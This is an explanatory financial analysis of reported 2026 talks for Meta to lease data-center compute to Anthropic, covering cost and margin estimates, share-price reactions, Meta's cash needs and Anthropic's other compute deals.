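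The number of chips also gives a rough estimate of power use. Nvidia's standard rack uses about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, and Colossus 1 has nearly the same ratio. On that basis, 108,000 chips need about 150 megawatts and 50,000 need about 70. SpaceX's two leases would bring in about $33 billion and $72 billion a year per gigawatt, one below and one above SemiAnalysis's estimate of $50 billion.

### What a gigawatt costs

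Meta's profit depends on what the machines cost. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, including $14 billion for everything except computing hardware.

The financing for one of Meta's data centers gives some support for the $14 billion figure. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan for New Data Center Deal* (2026) reported that Meta was arranging about $13 billion for its site in El Paso, Texas, which Meta describes as a one-gigawatt data center. Bloomberg did not say whether the money would pay for chips, but the amount is close to Epoch AI's estimate excluding chips.

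An early draft of SpaceX's prospectus gave a much lower figure. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that SpaceX built its first two Colossus II clusters for $2.7 million per megawatt, or $2.7 billion per gigawatt. That almost certainly excludes the chips, because at 1.4 kilowatts per chip it comes to less than $4,000 each, while Epoch AI's estimate implies about $42,000 per chip for computing hardware alone. Morningstar's suggestion that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month therefore leaves out the largest cost.

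The next table turns Epoch AI's estimate into a yearly cost. The lifetimes, electricity price and other running costs are assumptions, not figures from Meta.

| Cost per gigawatt of server power | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware, $30 billion | Lasts five years | $6.0 billion |
| Buildings, power supply and cooling, $14 billion | Last 20 years | $0.7 billion |
| Electricity | 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, at full load, with 30% extra for cooling and other site needs | $0.8 billion |
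| Staff, repairs, insurance and other costs | 3% of the hardware's price each year | $0.9 billion |
| Total | | $8.4 billion |

A gigawatt supports about 714,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, or 6.26 billion chip-hours a year. The cost per chip-hour is therefore:

$8.4 billion ÷ 6.26 billion = $1.34

### Meta's profit at different rents

The table's columns cover the range of B200 prices in 2026. Anthropic pays $5 billion a year in every column, so Meta has to supply fewer chips when the price is higher.

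| | $2.31 per chip-hour | $4.00 per chip-hour | $4.95 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 247,000 | 143,000 | 115,000 |
| Server power | 346 megawatts | 200 megawatts | 161 megawatts |
| Cost to build and equip | $15.2 billion | $8.8 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Yearly cost, including depreciation | $2.9 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Yearly operating profit | $2.1 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.6 billion |
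| Operating margin | 42% | 66% | 73% |

At $4.00, the profit would be about 4% of Meta's operating income at its second-quarter rate, twice the lease's share of Meta's revenue. Meta's operating margin that quarter was 31%, so the lease would earn more profit per dollar of revenue than Meta as a whole.

The most important assumption is how long the chips last. If they last three years, the cost rises to $1.98 per chip-hour and the margin at a price of $4.00 falls to 50%. If they last six, the cost is $1.18 and the margin is 70%. Hardware may also make up more of the total than the 68% in Epoch AI's estimate. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts GPUs and other equipment at around 80% of a data center's cost. If the total stayed at $44 billion, that share would raise the yearly cost by about a tenth.

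Operating profit also leaves out the cost of financing. Interest of 6% on the full $44 billion would add $2.6 billion a year per gigawatt, or 42 cents per chip-hour. The margin would then be 56% at a price of $4.00 per chip-hour and 24% at $2.31.

These margins apply to machines Meta would not otherwise own. If Meta leased out machines it was already running, its accounts would already include their depreciation, so reported profit would rise by almost the whole rent, minus what Meta had been earning from them. That lost income could be larger than any profit in the table.

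### If the lease ended early

An early exit would barely affect the monthly margin, but it would leave Meta with more of its investment still to recover. The next table shows the share of the site's construction and equipment costs that Meta would have recovered after paying for electricity and other running costs.

| Lease ends after | $2.31 per chip-hour | $4.00 per chip-hour | $4.95 per chip-hour |
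|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 22% | 40% | 50% |
| 12 months | 29% | 53% | 67% |
| 24 months | 58% | 106% | 133% |

At $4.00 per chip-hour, Meta would recover all its costs in two years and have three more years of use from the chips. If Anthropic left after nine months, Meta would still have $5.3 billion to recover. It would need to earn about $1.27 per chip-hour over the chips' remaining four and a quarter years to recover that and cover running costs. If the original rent had been $2.31, it would need $1.57.

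For comparison, the median rent for chips released from 2020 to 2023 was $1.60 in November 2026. Meta could probably recover its money if demand for older chips stayed this strong, but the lower rent would leave it almost no room for error. Sarı puts the median rent for even older chips at $1.06, down from $1.77 two years earlier, so a shortage doesn't protect the value of every old chip.

### What would the lease cost Anthropic?

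Anthropic's revenue is growing so fast that the same rent would take up a smaller share each quarter. Rent of $5 billion a year, or $1.25 billion a quarter, would have been 10.8% of revenue in the second quarter and 7.4% in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion, according to Deutscher's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026). By the end of October, Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and the annual rent would be about 6% of that.

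The lease would add proportionally even less to Anthropic's commitments. Its purchase commitments and leases totalled $900.9 billion in the November filing, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, so the full $10 billion would increase them by 1.1%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total in an earlier version of the filing excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments.

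Most of that money is due years from now, and some commitments run to 2045. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion in the 12 months from September 30, 2026, or 87% of its October run rate. Another $5 billion would raise that share to 93%. Revenue will probably keep growing, but Anthropic has much less room for error next year than you would guess from the 1.1%.

Anthropic has the cash to pay. Tully reports that it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, twelve times the maximum value of the lease. But six months' rent would be $2.5 billion, more than Anthropic's adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026. Without extra revenue, the lease would have turned that profit into a loss of about $0.9 billion.

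The revenue from the machines would depend on how Anthropic used them. Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter. At that average, $5 billion of compute would support $10.4 billion of revenue a year. But much of Anthropic's compute goes into research, which brings in no money at first. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.28 billion. That is $6.80 of revenue for each dollar spent serving customers. At that rate, $5 billion of compute used to serve customers would bring in about $34 billion, if customers wanted that much more.

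Both figures are too high if Meta charges more than Anthropic's other suppliers. At three times the usual price, the multiple that SemiAnalysis estimates for the SpaceX contract, each dollar would buy a third as much compute:

| Use of the machines | Yearly revenue at the usual price | Yearly revenue at three times the price |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's average mix of research and serving customers | $10.4 billion | $3.5 billion |
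| Serving customers only | $34 billion | $11 billion |

At the higher price, Anthropic would lose money on the average mix but could still profit by using the machines only for inference. This is another reason to think it wanted the machines mainly for inference, though an average is a weak guide to how much the next customer would pay.

### Which conclusions are reliable?

We can be most confident that the lease would be a small share of Meta's revenue, because that result doesn't depend on chip prices or costs. Meta would need about five leases of this size for compute to bring in a tenth of its revenue at the second-quarter rate.

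Meta would probably also cover its costs over a full two-year term, counting only two years of depreciation. At $2.31 per chip-hour, the lease would lose money if the chips lasted only three years and Meta paid 6% interest, but it would still make a profit if only one of those were true. Meta is less certain to recover its whole investment, because that depends on how long Anthropic stays and what the chips can earn afterwards.

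The number of chips is the least reliable result. Depending on the price, $417 million a month could rent 50,000 or 247,000 recent chips, so the deal's reported value is a poor guide to how much compute Anthropic would get.

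## How did investors and analysts read the news?

When Bloomberg reported on July 1, 2026, that Meta was building a cloud business, Meta's shares rose and those of CoreWeave and Nebius sank. The New York Times's report on the Anthropic talks, 16 days later, had a much smaller effect and came out during a worldwide fall in AI shares.

### Share prices in July

| Date | Change in share price | Other news at the time |
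|---|---|---|
| July 1 | Meta +8.8%, CoreWeave −13.9%, Nebius −17% | Investors were selling memory-chip shares |
| July 2 | CoreWeave −5% | Investors were moving out of AI hardware |
| Week to July 10 | Meta +15%, Nebius +4% | Meta released two AI models |
| July 16 | Nebius −13% | Chip shares fell |
| July 17 | Meta −2.8% | Chip shares fell again, worldwide |
| July 21 | Nebius +19% | Nvidia disclosed a stake in Nebius |
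| July 24 | Nebius −15% | Alphabet had just said it would rent more capacity |

The July 1 figures are closing prices from SiliconANGLE. Several outlets reported that Meta rose more than 10%, including Semafor, which last updated its article, *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026), while the market was still open. *Meta's cloud compute dreams* (Gioino, 2026) gave the rise as more than 7% and dated it to Tuesday, but July 1 was a Wednesday.

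The wider market explains little of that day's moves. Kiplinger's *Dow Closes Lower as Caterpillar Stock Slumps* reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell only 0.7%, although the memory-chip maker Micron lost 10.6%.

*CoreWeave Stock Plummets 14%* (Raghunath, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares fell again on July 2. The Motley Fool's *Why CoreWeave Stock Plummeted This Week* (2026) puts the full week's loss at 13.2%, so the shares must have risen about 6% before Bloomberg's report.

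Meta's shares also lost more than half of their July 1 gain within a day, going by prices reported before and after. They ended June at around $563, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). *Meta Platforms posts best weekly gain in more than two years* (Song, 2026) reported that they closed at $669.21 on July 10, up 15% for the week, which implies a price of about $582 on July 2.

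*Meta's best week since 2024, explained by one word* (Dina, 2026) credits the following week's rally to compute. Zuckerberg confirmed on July 9 that Meta was considering selling compute. But Meta also released an image model on July 7 and Muse Spark 1.1 on July 9, when it began charging developers for its models for the first time. There were also reports that Meta would start using a new chip of its own in September. The effects of so much good news in one week can't be separated.

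The shares were also cheap. In late June they cost about 13 times the profit analysts expected over the next 12 months, and by July 15 they cost about 16 times. That increase is enough to explain the whole 17% rise in the share price since the end of June, so investors had become more confident in Meta even though analysts were not forecasting much more profit.

Wolfe Research, cited by Dina, estimated that Meta could raise its earnings per share by around 20% for each gigawatt it rented out at about $25 billion a year. At that price, the reported Anthropic lease would take up 0.2 GW and add about 4% to earnings per share. Investors who bought the shares for Meta's cloud potential must have expected several more deals like it.

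### What happened on July 17?

Meta's shares were already falling when the Times published its story. They had been down as much as 6% but had narrowed the loss to about 3% by midday, according to Webull's *The $10 Billion Reason META Stock Is in Focus Today*. They closed 2.79% lower at $646.01, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026).

Webull took the recovery as a sign that investors liked the deal. Rooprai and Wang wrote more cautiously that Meta's losses shrank "slightly" after the report. Chip shares also won back nearly all their losses around midday before falling again, so Meta might have recovered without the news. Alphabet closed down 2.17%, similar to Meta's loss.

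The sell-off had other causes. Choe (2026), in *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing*, points to fears that chip shares had become too expensive and to Kimi K3, a low-cost model from the Chinese company Moonshot that could reduce demand for chips. Oil prices were also rising because of the war with Iran.

Investors lost their enthusiasm when Meta reported second-quarter results on July 29. The shares fell as much as 10% in after-hours trading, even though Zuckerberg told analysts that evening about offers to buy compute at a premium. Fortune (2026) reported that costs had risen 55% and that operating income from Meta's apps had dropped from $25.0 billion to $23.4 billion. On July 30 the shares touched $524.88, according to Trading Economics' *Meta Stock Price Hits 4-week High* (2026), about 7% below their price before the cloud report. The prospect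 of selling compute did not make up for weak profits and cash flow.

### Had Meta built too much?

Semafor's Hoffman (2026) read the cloud plan as a sign that too few people were using Meta's own models. In *Meta money grab is a plea to investors*, she called a surplus "a bad look, at best" for a company that had complained of a shortage. At worst, she wrote, Meta couldn't find anything better to do with its chips. She thought the plan was mainly a response to shareholders, who had seen Amazon and Alphabet increase spending just as fast but report large gains in cloud revenue.

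Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues rejected this view on July 2. They calculated that Meta had contracted for more than 5 GW of capacity in the first half of 2026, counting only cloud services and space in other companies' data centers. They expected its buying to accelerate and its 2027 capital expenditure to be "shockingly high". They wrote that most of the new capacity would still go to Meta's AI lab, and that Meta also believed it could make its advertising models more than ten times as complex.

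Meta's later accounts support their forecast about buying. Its non-cancelable commitments rose by about $112 billion in the second quarter. Capital expenditure grew from about $31 billion in the second quarter to $34.9 billion in the third, and Meta raised the low end of its full-year forecast from $125 billion to $135 billion. Reaching even the low end would require spending around $50 billion in the fourth quarter. It is too early to check the prediction for 2027.

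But this evidence doesn't rule out Semafor's explanation, because a company that has overestimated demand for its products will also keep ordering machines until it notices the mistake. To settle the question, investors would need to know how busy Meta's existing machines were, which spending figures don't measure. Susan Li's statement that Meta was "supply constrained" is more relevant, but she had an obvious interest in defending the spending.

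Capacity's *Meta's $48bn cloud question* (2026) describes a less embarrassing reason for a surplus. A large training run can keep a cluster almost fully busy for weeks, after which its use drops to 30–50% until the next run. This could explain why Meta had machines to rent for short periods, but Anthropic wanted them for two years and would presumably have used them during Meta's training runs too. The article also mentions analysts who thought Meta had no spare capacity and would have to scale back its own AI plans to sell any.

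The Anthropic lease was also too small to show that Meta had overbuilt. The Motley Fool's *Why Meta Platforms Stock Surged This Week* (2026) reports that Meta expected to have 7 GW of computing capacity in 2026 and 14 GW in 2027. Even at a low rental price, Anthropic would have taken about 0.35 GW, or 5% of the 2026 total. A company could easily have 5% of its machines doing work worth less than the rent.

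A series of much larger leases would be more worrying. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect that the capacity Meta sells will "skyrocket" if its AI lab fails.

### A distraction or a form of insurance?

Mark Douglas, chief executive of the television advertising company MNTN, told Gioino that selling compute was a "detour" for Meta. He thought a business with perhaps ten customers was a poor fit for a company with billions of users, since few companies can use raw data center space. He also doubted that Meta had the right people, because those who are good at starting businesses usually work at their own startups.

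His point about the number of customers is strong, because Meta would have only a few other companies to approach if Anthropic left. The staffing problem matters less for a single lease than for a public cloud.

Douglas also expected American data centers to look unattractive in "literally two years", as Saudi Arabia opened large sites with cheap power. If he is right, a two-year lease would end just as Meta's machines became harder to rent out. But that would be a reason for Meta to sign a tenant quickly rather than stay out of the business.

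The opposing view is that selling compute protects Meta if its AI products disappoint. MarketBeat's *Meta and Cloud Computing* described this as a way to manage the risk of overbuilding. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues went further and argued that Meta could safely keep buying compute because the company had several profitable uses for it. Angelo Zino, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, told Bloomberg that investors had lacked trust in Meta and that showing "some diversification" could help the shares.

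How well this insurance works depends on why Meta's products disappoint. If people choose Claude or ChatGPT over Meta's models, Anthropic and OpenAI will need more machines, and Meta can charge them a good price. If demand for AI falls across the industry, Meta's products and rental income will both suffer. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues mostly describe the first case. Investors who feared an AI bubble were worried about the second, and selling compute would do little to protect Meta from that.

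### Why neocloud investors worried

Meta was one of the neoclouds' largest customers and might now compete with them. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that both companies depended on Meta to grow and that Meta "may not need them anymore", according to Tom's Hardware. Meta's contracts with CoreWeave were worth about $35 billion in April, roughly a quarter of the backlog CoreWeave reported for the third quarter.

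Competition from Meta could also push down rental prices. Mark Mahaney of Evercore ISI estimated that Meta could earn $10 billion to $20 billion a year from spare compute, according to Benzinga's *Nebius Extends Slide as Competition Fears Overshadow Rapid Capacity Growth* (2026). CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $14.6 billion a year, so Meta could become a seller of about the same size. Within a day of Bloomberg's report, the Japanese investment company SoftBank also confirmed plans for a neocloud, according to Capacity.

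The neoclouds' existing contracts limit the danger. CoreWeave's latest deal with Meta runs until the end of 2032, and Meta still has to pay if it builds its own capacity. Meta has also agreed to take up to $15 billion of Nebius's unsold capacity, so if Nebius lost customers to Meta, Meta might have to rent some of that capacity itself. The larger risk for both neoclouds is that Meta won't sign new contracts.

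Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called the sell-off a mistake because they expected Meta to keep placing large orders with CoreWeave and Nebius. Demand from other customers was also plentiful. In late July, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said the company would rent more outside capacity in the third quarter as a "bridging strategy", according to Webull. Nebius later reported that second-quarter revenue had grown 454% to $582.3 million and that it had signed four large contracts, according to Benzinga's *Why Is Nebius Stock Surging Friday?* (2026).

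These results show there was room for another seller in 2026. They give less reason to expect the same in 2028, when Meta and others will have far more capacity and many of today's machines will be old. CoreWeave's shares rose after Ashkenazi's remark but lost the gain the next day, which suggests investors had similar doubts.

### Would the lease be circular financing?

In circular financing, a company invests in a customer or lends it money, and the customer uses that money to buy the company's products. Suppose a chip maker invests $2 billion in a cloud company, which spends it all on chips that cost $800 million to make. The chip maker reports $2 billion in revenue and $1.2 billion in profit, but it has $800 million less cash. It also owns a stake in the cloud company, which could lose its value if the cloud company can't find customers.

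Nvidia disclosed a 9.3% stake in Nebius in July, according to *Nebius stock surged after Nvidia disclosed a 9.3% stake* (Tolomia, 2026). *Nebius Stock Surges 19% Following Nvidia Disclosure of Passive Stake* (Raghunath, 2026) mentions a planned $2 billion investment. Nebius buys Nvidia's chips and rents them to real customers, so its demand isn't fake, but some of Nvidia's sales may depend on Nvidia's own money.

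Semafor called Meta's cloud plan part of AI's "circular economy" and compared it to SpaceX's lease with Anthropic. But a plain lease between Meta and Anthropic would not be circular financing. Under the reported terms, Anthropic would pay rent and Meta would supply machines. No report mentions Meta investing in Anthropic, lending it money or guaranteeing its debts, any of which could make the deal circular.

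The rent could still be part of a longer circle of payments. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic could use some of that money to pay Meta, which buys chips from Nvidia. Nobody can trace individual dollars through Anthropic's accounts, but Anthropic would not need Nvidia's money for the rent, which would be only about a tenth of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue.

Meta might also become a large customer for Claude, as Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected. If Anthropic paid Meta $5 billion a year for compute and Meta paid Anthropic $2 billion for Claude, the two companies would together report $7 billion of revenue from a net payment of only $3 billion. This would be harmless if each company needed what it bought and paid a normal price, but misleading if either bought extra to raise the other's reported sales.

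## Did the two companies reach an agreement?

As of early December 2026, there is no known announcement or news report that Meta and Anthropic have signed a lease or ended their talks. The July 17 stories, including The Next Web's, are still the latest accounts of the talks.

The companies may still be negotiating, may have quietly given up, or may have signed a contract without announcing it. The lease would be small compared with Meta's revenue and Anthropic's other commitments, so it would be easy to miss in their accounts.

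### Was Anthropic already paying rent?

Meta's revenue makes it unlikely that Anthropic paid the full rent during the summer. Meta (2026) reported $64.6 billion of revenue for July to September. Only about $1.1 billion of it came from sources other than ads and Reality Labs, according to an abridged translation of Meta's October 21 earnings call in *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), published by the Chinese financial portal East Money (东方财富网).

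Meta would probably count rent from Anthropic in this "Other" revenue, which rose only about $0.1 billion from the second quarter. That increase equals about a week's rent at $417 million a month. Susan Li still attributed this revenue mainly to WhatsApp messaging and subscriptions.

These figures end on September 30, so they don't rule out a contract that started later. They also don't rule out one with low payments at first while Meta handed over the machines, as in Anthropic's SpaceX lease. Meta's fourth-quarter forecast doesn't show whether there is a contract either, because its revenue range of $73 billion to $76 billion is $3 billion wide, and a full quarter's rent would be $1.25 billion.

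### What Meta said about selling compute in October

In July, Mark Zuckerberg listed selling compute directly among the services Meta might offer. In his prepared remarks on October 21, as translated by 东方财富网, he talked instead about selling access to Meta's models. He described training as a large fixed cost and said a company with a leading model should take on as much high-margin inference as it can. His examples were Meta's API, its programming tool Muse Code, and other services for businesses.

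He had made the same argument for "selling intelligence" in July, but Meta now had a better model and a new organisation to sell it.

Meta had announced that organisation, Meta Enterprise Platform, on September 28. *“Next major pillar”: Zuckerberg launches Meta Enterprise Platform* (Dina, 2026) reports that it will sell Muse and Meta's other AI tools to businesses under CJ Desai, the chief executive of the database company MongoDB. *Meta is starting an enterprise business to justify its massive AI spending* (Bell, 2026) presents it as a way to show a return on Meta's data centers. In July, investors had hoped compute sales would do the same. The platform could give Meta some of the business sales staff it lacked in July, but its customers would compete with any tenant for machines.

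Zuckerberg admitted that he couldn't predict how quickly the platform would grow. If businesses are slow to buy Meta's models, Meta will have less use for the machines reserved for those models, and renting them out will be more attractive.

The site's summary of the analysts' questions mentions Muse's shortage of compute but not a lease or sales of raw capacity. Someone may have raised the subject in a passing remark that the summary left out, but it evidently wasn't a main topic.

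There is no known report of any other company renting Meta's machines. In September, *Meta Is About to Become Mega Cloud Operator* (Duprey, 2026) presented Meta as a future rival to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The article didn't name a buyer, and its evidence that customers wanted raw compute was Zuckerberg's July remark about offers at a premium.

### How much compute does Muse need?

Muse is a personal agent, a program that uses an AI model to do tasks for its user, such as shopping or managing a calendar. Meta has launched it only in the United States and Canada. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, dates the launch to August. But Riley (2026), in *Meta beats on revenue and splits its stock with nonvoting shares*, reports that more than 10 million people set up accounts in about six weeks before the October call, which suggests a launch in early September.

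Riley also reports that Meta had not launched Muse globally because the service takes so much computing power to run. This is better evidence of a shortage than Li's general statements in July, because Meta was holding back a product it considered one of its most successful. Meta was also still buying from others, since Li named outside cloud services and other companies' AI models among the reasons for Meta's rising costs in the third quarter.

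The product was small by Meta's standards. Roughly 2.5 million people used it on any given day, about a quarter of those who had set it up. Zuckerberg said Meta was building enough capacity over the next several years to serve more than a billion Muse users. He also expected Muse to use compute more than ten times as efficiently within a year.

Both changes affect how many machines Muse will need. If people keep using it as much as they do now, then:

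compute needed = current compute × (accounts ÷ 10 million) ÷ efficiency gain

| Muse accounts | Compute needed at today's efficiency | Compute needed if Muse is ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Same as now | One-tenth |
| 50 million | 5 times as much | Half |
| 100 million | 10 times as much | Same as now |
| 1 billion | 100 times as much | 10 times as much |

If Meta reaches its efficiency target, it could serve 100 million accounts with the machines that Muse uses today. It would have machines to spare only if Muse grew more slowly than that. Meta is already delaying launches in other countries, so it would probably use the improvement to reach more people before it rented any machines out.

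The launch also weakens the idea that Meta could rent out machines because its personal agents weren't ready. Meta needed those machines for Muse from September, long before a two-year lease would have ended. It could have used its right to end the lease early, but Anthropic would then have had the machines for only a few months.

Muse earns little so far because most people use it for free. Meta plans to take a commission from merchants and to charge for subscriptions that include its best models. More than a quarter of Muse's users have used it for shopping, with an average order above $200. Meta has not given a commission rate.

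If serving Muse's first 10 million accounts takes as many machines as Anthropic wanted, Muse would have to earn $500 a year from each account to match rent of $5 billion a year. Zuckerberg said Meta's existing apps earn hundreds of dollars a year from each American user, and he expects Muse to earn more than that in the long run. If he is right, Meta should keep the machines. But he also said it would take time, while a tenant would pay every month from the start.

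### A closer competitor

On October 12, Meta released Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the full version beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several popular benchmarks, including DeepSWE, a set of coding tasks.

A better model makes Meta's computing capacity more valuable to Meta, because customers are more likely to pay to use the model. It also gives Meta more to lose by renting that capacity to Anthropic. Extra capacity for Claude would have taken few customers from Meta when its models were further behind, but now that the models are closer, a business that Anthropic turns away for lack of capacity might choose Muse Wonder.

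Meta also has other uses for its computing capacity. Zuckerberg said that a larger model was in development and that Meta was testing whether Muse Wonder could autonomously improve the company's recommendation and advertising systems. He said Meta had not yet found a limit to how much compute its core business could use.

Meta is developing a smaller model that it expects to match Muse Wonder while using less compute, which could reduce the shortage. As with Muse, this would leave capacity for a tenant only if Meta's use grew more slowly than its efficiency.

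### Meta's growing need for cash

Muse left Meta with less compute to spare, and the company's building program left it with less cash. The second-quarter figures below come from Meta and Duprey, and the third-quarter figures come from Riley and Li's remarks on the call.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $31.86 billion | $32.79 billion |
| Capital expenditure, including finance lease principal | $31.08 billion | $34.91 billion |
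| Free cash flow | $0.78 billion | −$2.12 billion |
| Cash and marketable securities at the end of the quarter | $90.3 billion | $82.4 billion |
| Debt at the end of the quarter | $83.7 billion | $83.7 billion |

The fourth quarter will probably be worse, because Meta has to spend about $50 billion to reach even the low end of its latest spending forecast for 2026. If revenue reached the top of Meta's forecast, it would be $11.4 billion higher than in the third quarter. Even if all of that increase became cash, operations would generate about $44 billion, leaving Meta at least $5 billion short. Three months of rent from Anthropic would cover at most a quarter of that gap.

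Meta also has large legal bills. It will pay about $18 billion over the next decade under its August settlement with the states, so most of the settlement's cost has yet to affect its cash flow. On October 21 a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay another $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Gerut reported. Meta plans to appeal the penalties, which equal five years of rent from Anthropic at the highest reported price.

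### Other ways to raise money

Meta was already sharing the cost of new data centers with investment firms. On July 28, eleven days after the Times's report, Meta announced a venture with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, to develop its one-gigawatt site in El Paso. Deutscher compares this with Hyperion, Meta's five-gigawatt campus in Louisiana, to which the investment firm Blue Owl Capital has committed $7 billion.

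The El Paso site could eventually give Meta more room for a tenant. At one gigawatt, it would have about three to seven times the capacity the Anthropic lease would probably need. But even a 100-megawatt data center can take about two years to build on an empty site, so El Paso was unlikely to provide machines in time for a lease that began in 2026.

In October, Meta announced a new class of nonvoting stock, Class C, on the day of its third-quarter results. After the company's amended charter takes effect on January 19, 2027, shareholders will get one Class C share for each share they own. Meta can then issue more Class C shares to raise money without reducing Zuckerberg's voting control.

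Meta told investors that day that it had no specific plans to raise money with the new shares. On October 26 it announced that it would sell up to $95 billion of stock to pay for data centers, in two stages:

- The first sales are worth $35 billion. They consist of about $22.5 billion of common stock and $12.5 billion of securities that will turn into common stock on August 15, 2029.
- From early 2027, Meta plans to sell up to $60 billion more, a little at a time, at market prices.

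The first stage can't include Class C shares, because they won't exist until January. The second could.

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of the first shares. All three supply Meta with chips or help design them, so Meta could spend some of their investment on their products. Such a deal is closer to circular financing than a plain lease to Anthropic would be, although $5 billion is a small part of what Meta spends.

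At its share price in mid-September, Meta was worth about $1.75 trillion, so selling $95 billion of stock would give new investors about 5% of the company. This would dilute existing shareholders, but Meta would keep all its machines. The sale could raise more than nine times as much as the full Anthropic lease.

### Cash now or compute later?

A lease brings in money immediately, while a product like Muse may not make a profit for years. To compare the two, Meta has to reduce the value of future money by what it costs to raise money today. If its own use of some machines will be worth *V* after *t* years, and raising money costs a rate *r* each year, that use is worth this much now:

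*V* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

Suppose a tenant offers Meta $100 million today to use a block of machines. If Meta uses the block for its own product instead, the benefit will arrive in three years. The table shows what that benefit is worth today and which choice is better.

| Value of Meta's own use in three years | Raising money costs 5% a year | Raising money costs 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $130 million | $112 million: keep the machines | $98 million: rent them out |
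| $150 million | $130 million: keep the machines | $113 million: keep the machines |

In the first row, a higher cost of money makes renting out the machines the better choice. In the second, a more valuable product makes them worth keeping even when money is expensive. Both pressures on Meta grew in the autumn, when it was spending more cash than it generated but also had a popular product that it couldn't offer in most countries.

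The shortage of compute probably mattered more than the need for cash. Meta could raise far more from sources such as share sales and joint ventures than Anthropic would pay, but working machines were harder to replace. Meta also planned to spend less on virtual reality and expected the operating loss at Reality Labs to narrow to about $15 billion next year. Investors seemed more patient than in July, as Meta's shares rose after the October results even though free cash flow had turned negative.

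This would be a good reason for Meta to turn Anthropic down or offer it fewer machines, but it is not evidence that Meta did either. Some of Meta's machines could still suit Anthropic better than they suited Muse, and the price Anthropic offered may have changed since June.

### Where else did Anthropic find capacity?

Anthropic kept signing contracts with other suppliers. The table shows the ones reported in the six weeks after July 17.

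| Supplier | Reported | Value | Capacity | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, which designs GPUs | July 22 | Not given | Up to 2 GW | Not given |
| Volta, a new cloud company | August 4 | $10 billion | Not given | Six years |
| Nscale, a British neocloud | August 26 | $45 billion | 460 megawatts | Six years |

The AMD agreement, described in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026), came five days after the report of the Meta talks. Its maximum of 2 gigawatts is at least five times the power the Meta lease would probably need. But the chips still need a data center, and Anthropic has to adapt Claude to run on them.

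Volta's contract has the same headline value as the proposed Meta lease, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* that Volta's runs for six years. If Anthropic pays evenly, it will pay Volta about $139 million a month, a third of what it would have paid Meta. Volta was also a less certain source of working machines, because it had launched only a week earlier, while Meta already had large data centers.

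The larger Nscale contract is for a campus in West Virginia. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*, gives the price and term, and Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, gives the capacity. Together they make it possible to estimate the price of power:

$45 billion ÷ 6 years ÷ 0.46 GW = $16.3 billion per gigawatt a year

That is about half of the $33 billion estimated earlier for Anthropic's SpaceX lease, and a third of SemiAnalysis's figure of $50 billion for such contracts. The figures may use different measures of power, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Anthropic pays much less when it commits for longer and waits. At Nscale's price, $5 billion a year would rent about 300 megawatts.

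*Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing capacity* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the campus as planned, so Anthropic would have to wait for it and could not use it to relieve a shortage that summer. The Volta and Nscale contracts also last three times as long as the proposed Meta lease, so they suit a long-term need better than a temporary one.

By September, Anthropic's compute deals over 11 months totaled $517 billion. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the deals to unexpected demand for Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), which relays the count, puts the capacity at 14.8 GW and says Anthropic will use it over the coming years. An unnamed source said Anthropic had earlier reserved another 1 to 2 GW.

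The Meta lease would have added only about 1% to 2% to those 14.8 GW. Its main attraction was that Meta might have machines ready immediately, which none of the later contracts clearly offered.

Anthropic was also trying to secure electricity. According to *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026), the company agreed in November to spend $3.4 billion on gas-powered generating equipment for data centers, the largest purchase of its kind by an AI company. With its own generators, Anthropic would depend less on grid connections, but it would still need chips and buildings.

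Even so, Anthropic's revenue rose by about 46% from the second quarter to the third without any known help from Meta. Some of that growth could have come from higher prices or more efficient software rather than extra machines. Anthropic may still have turned away customers that it could have served with Meta's machines.
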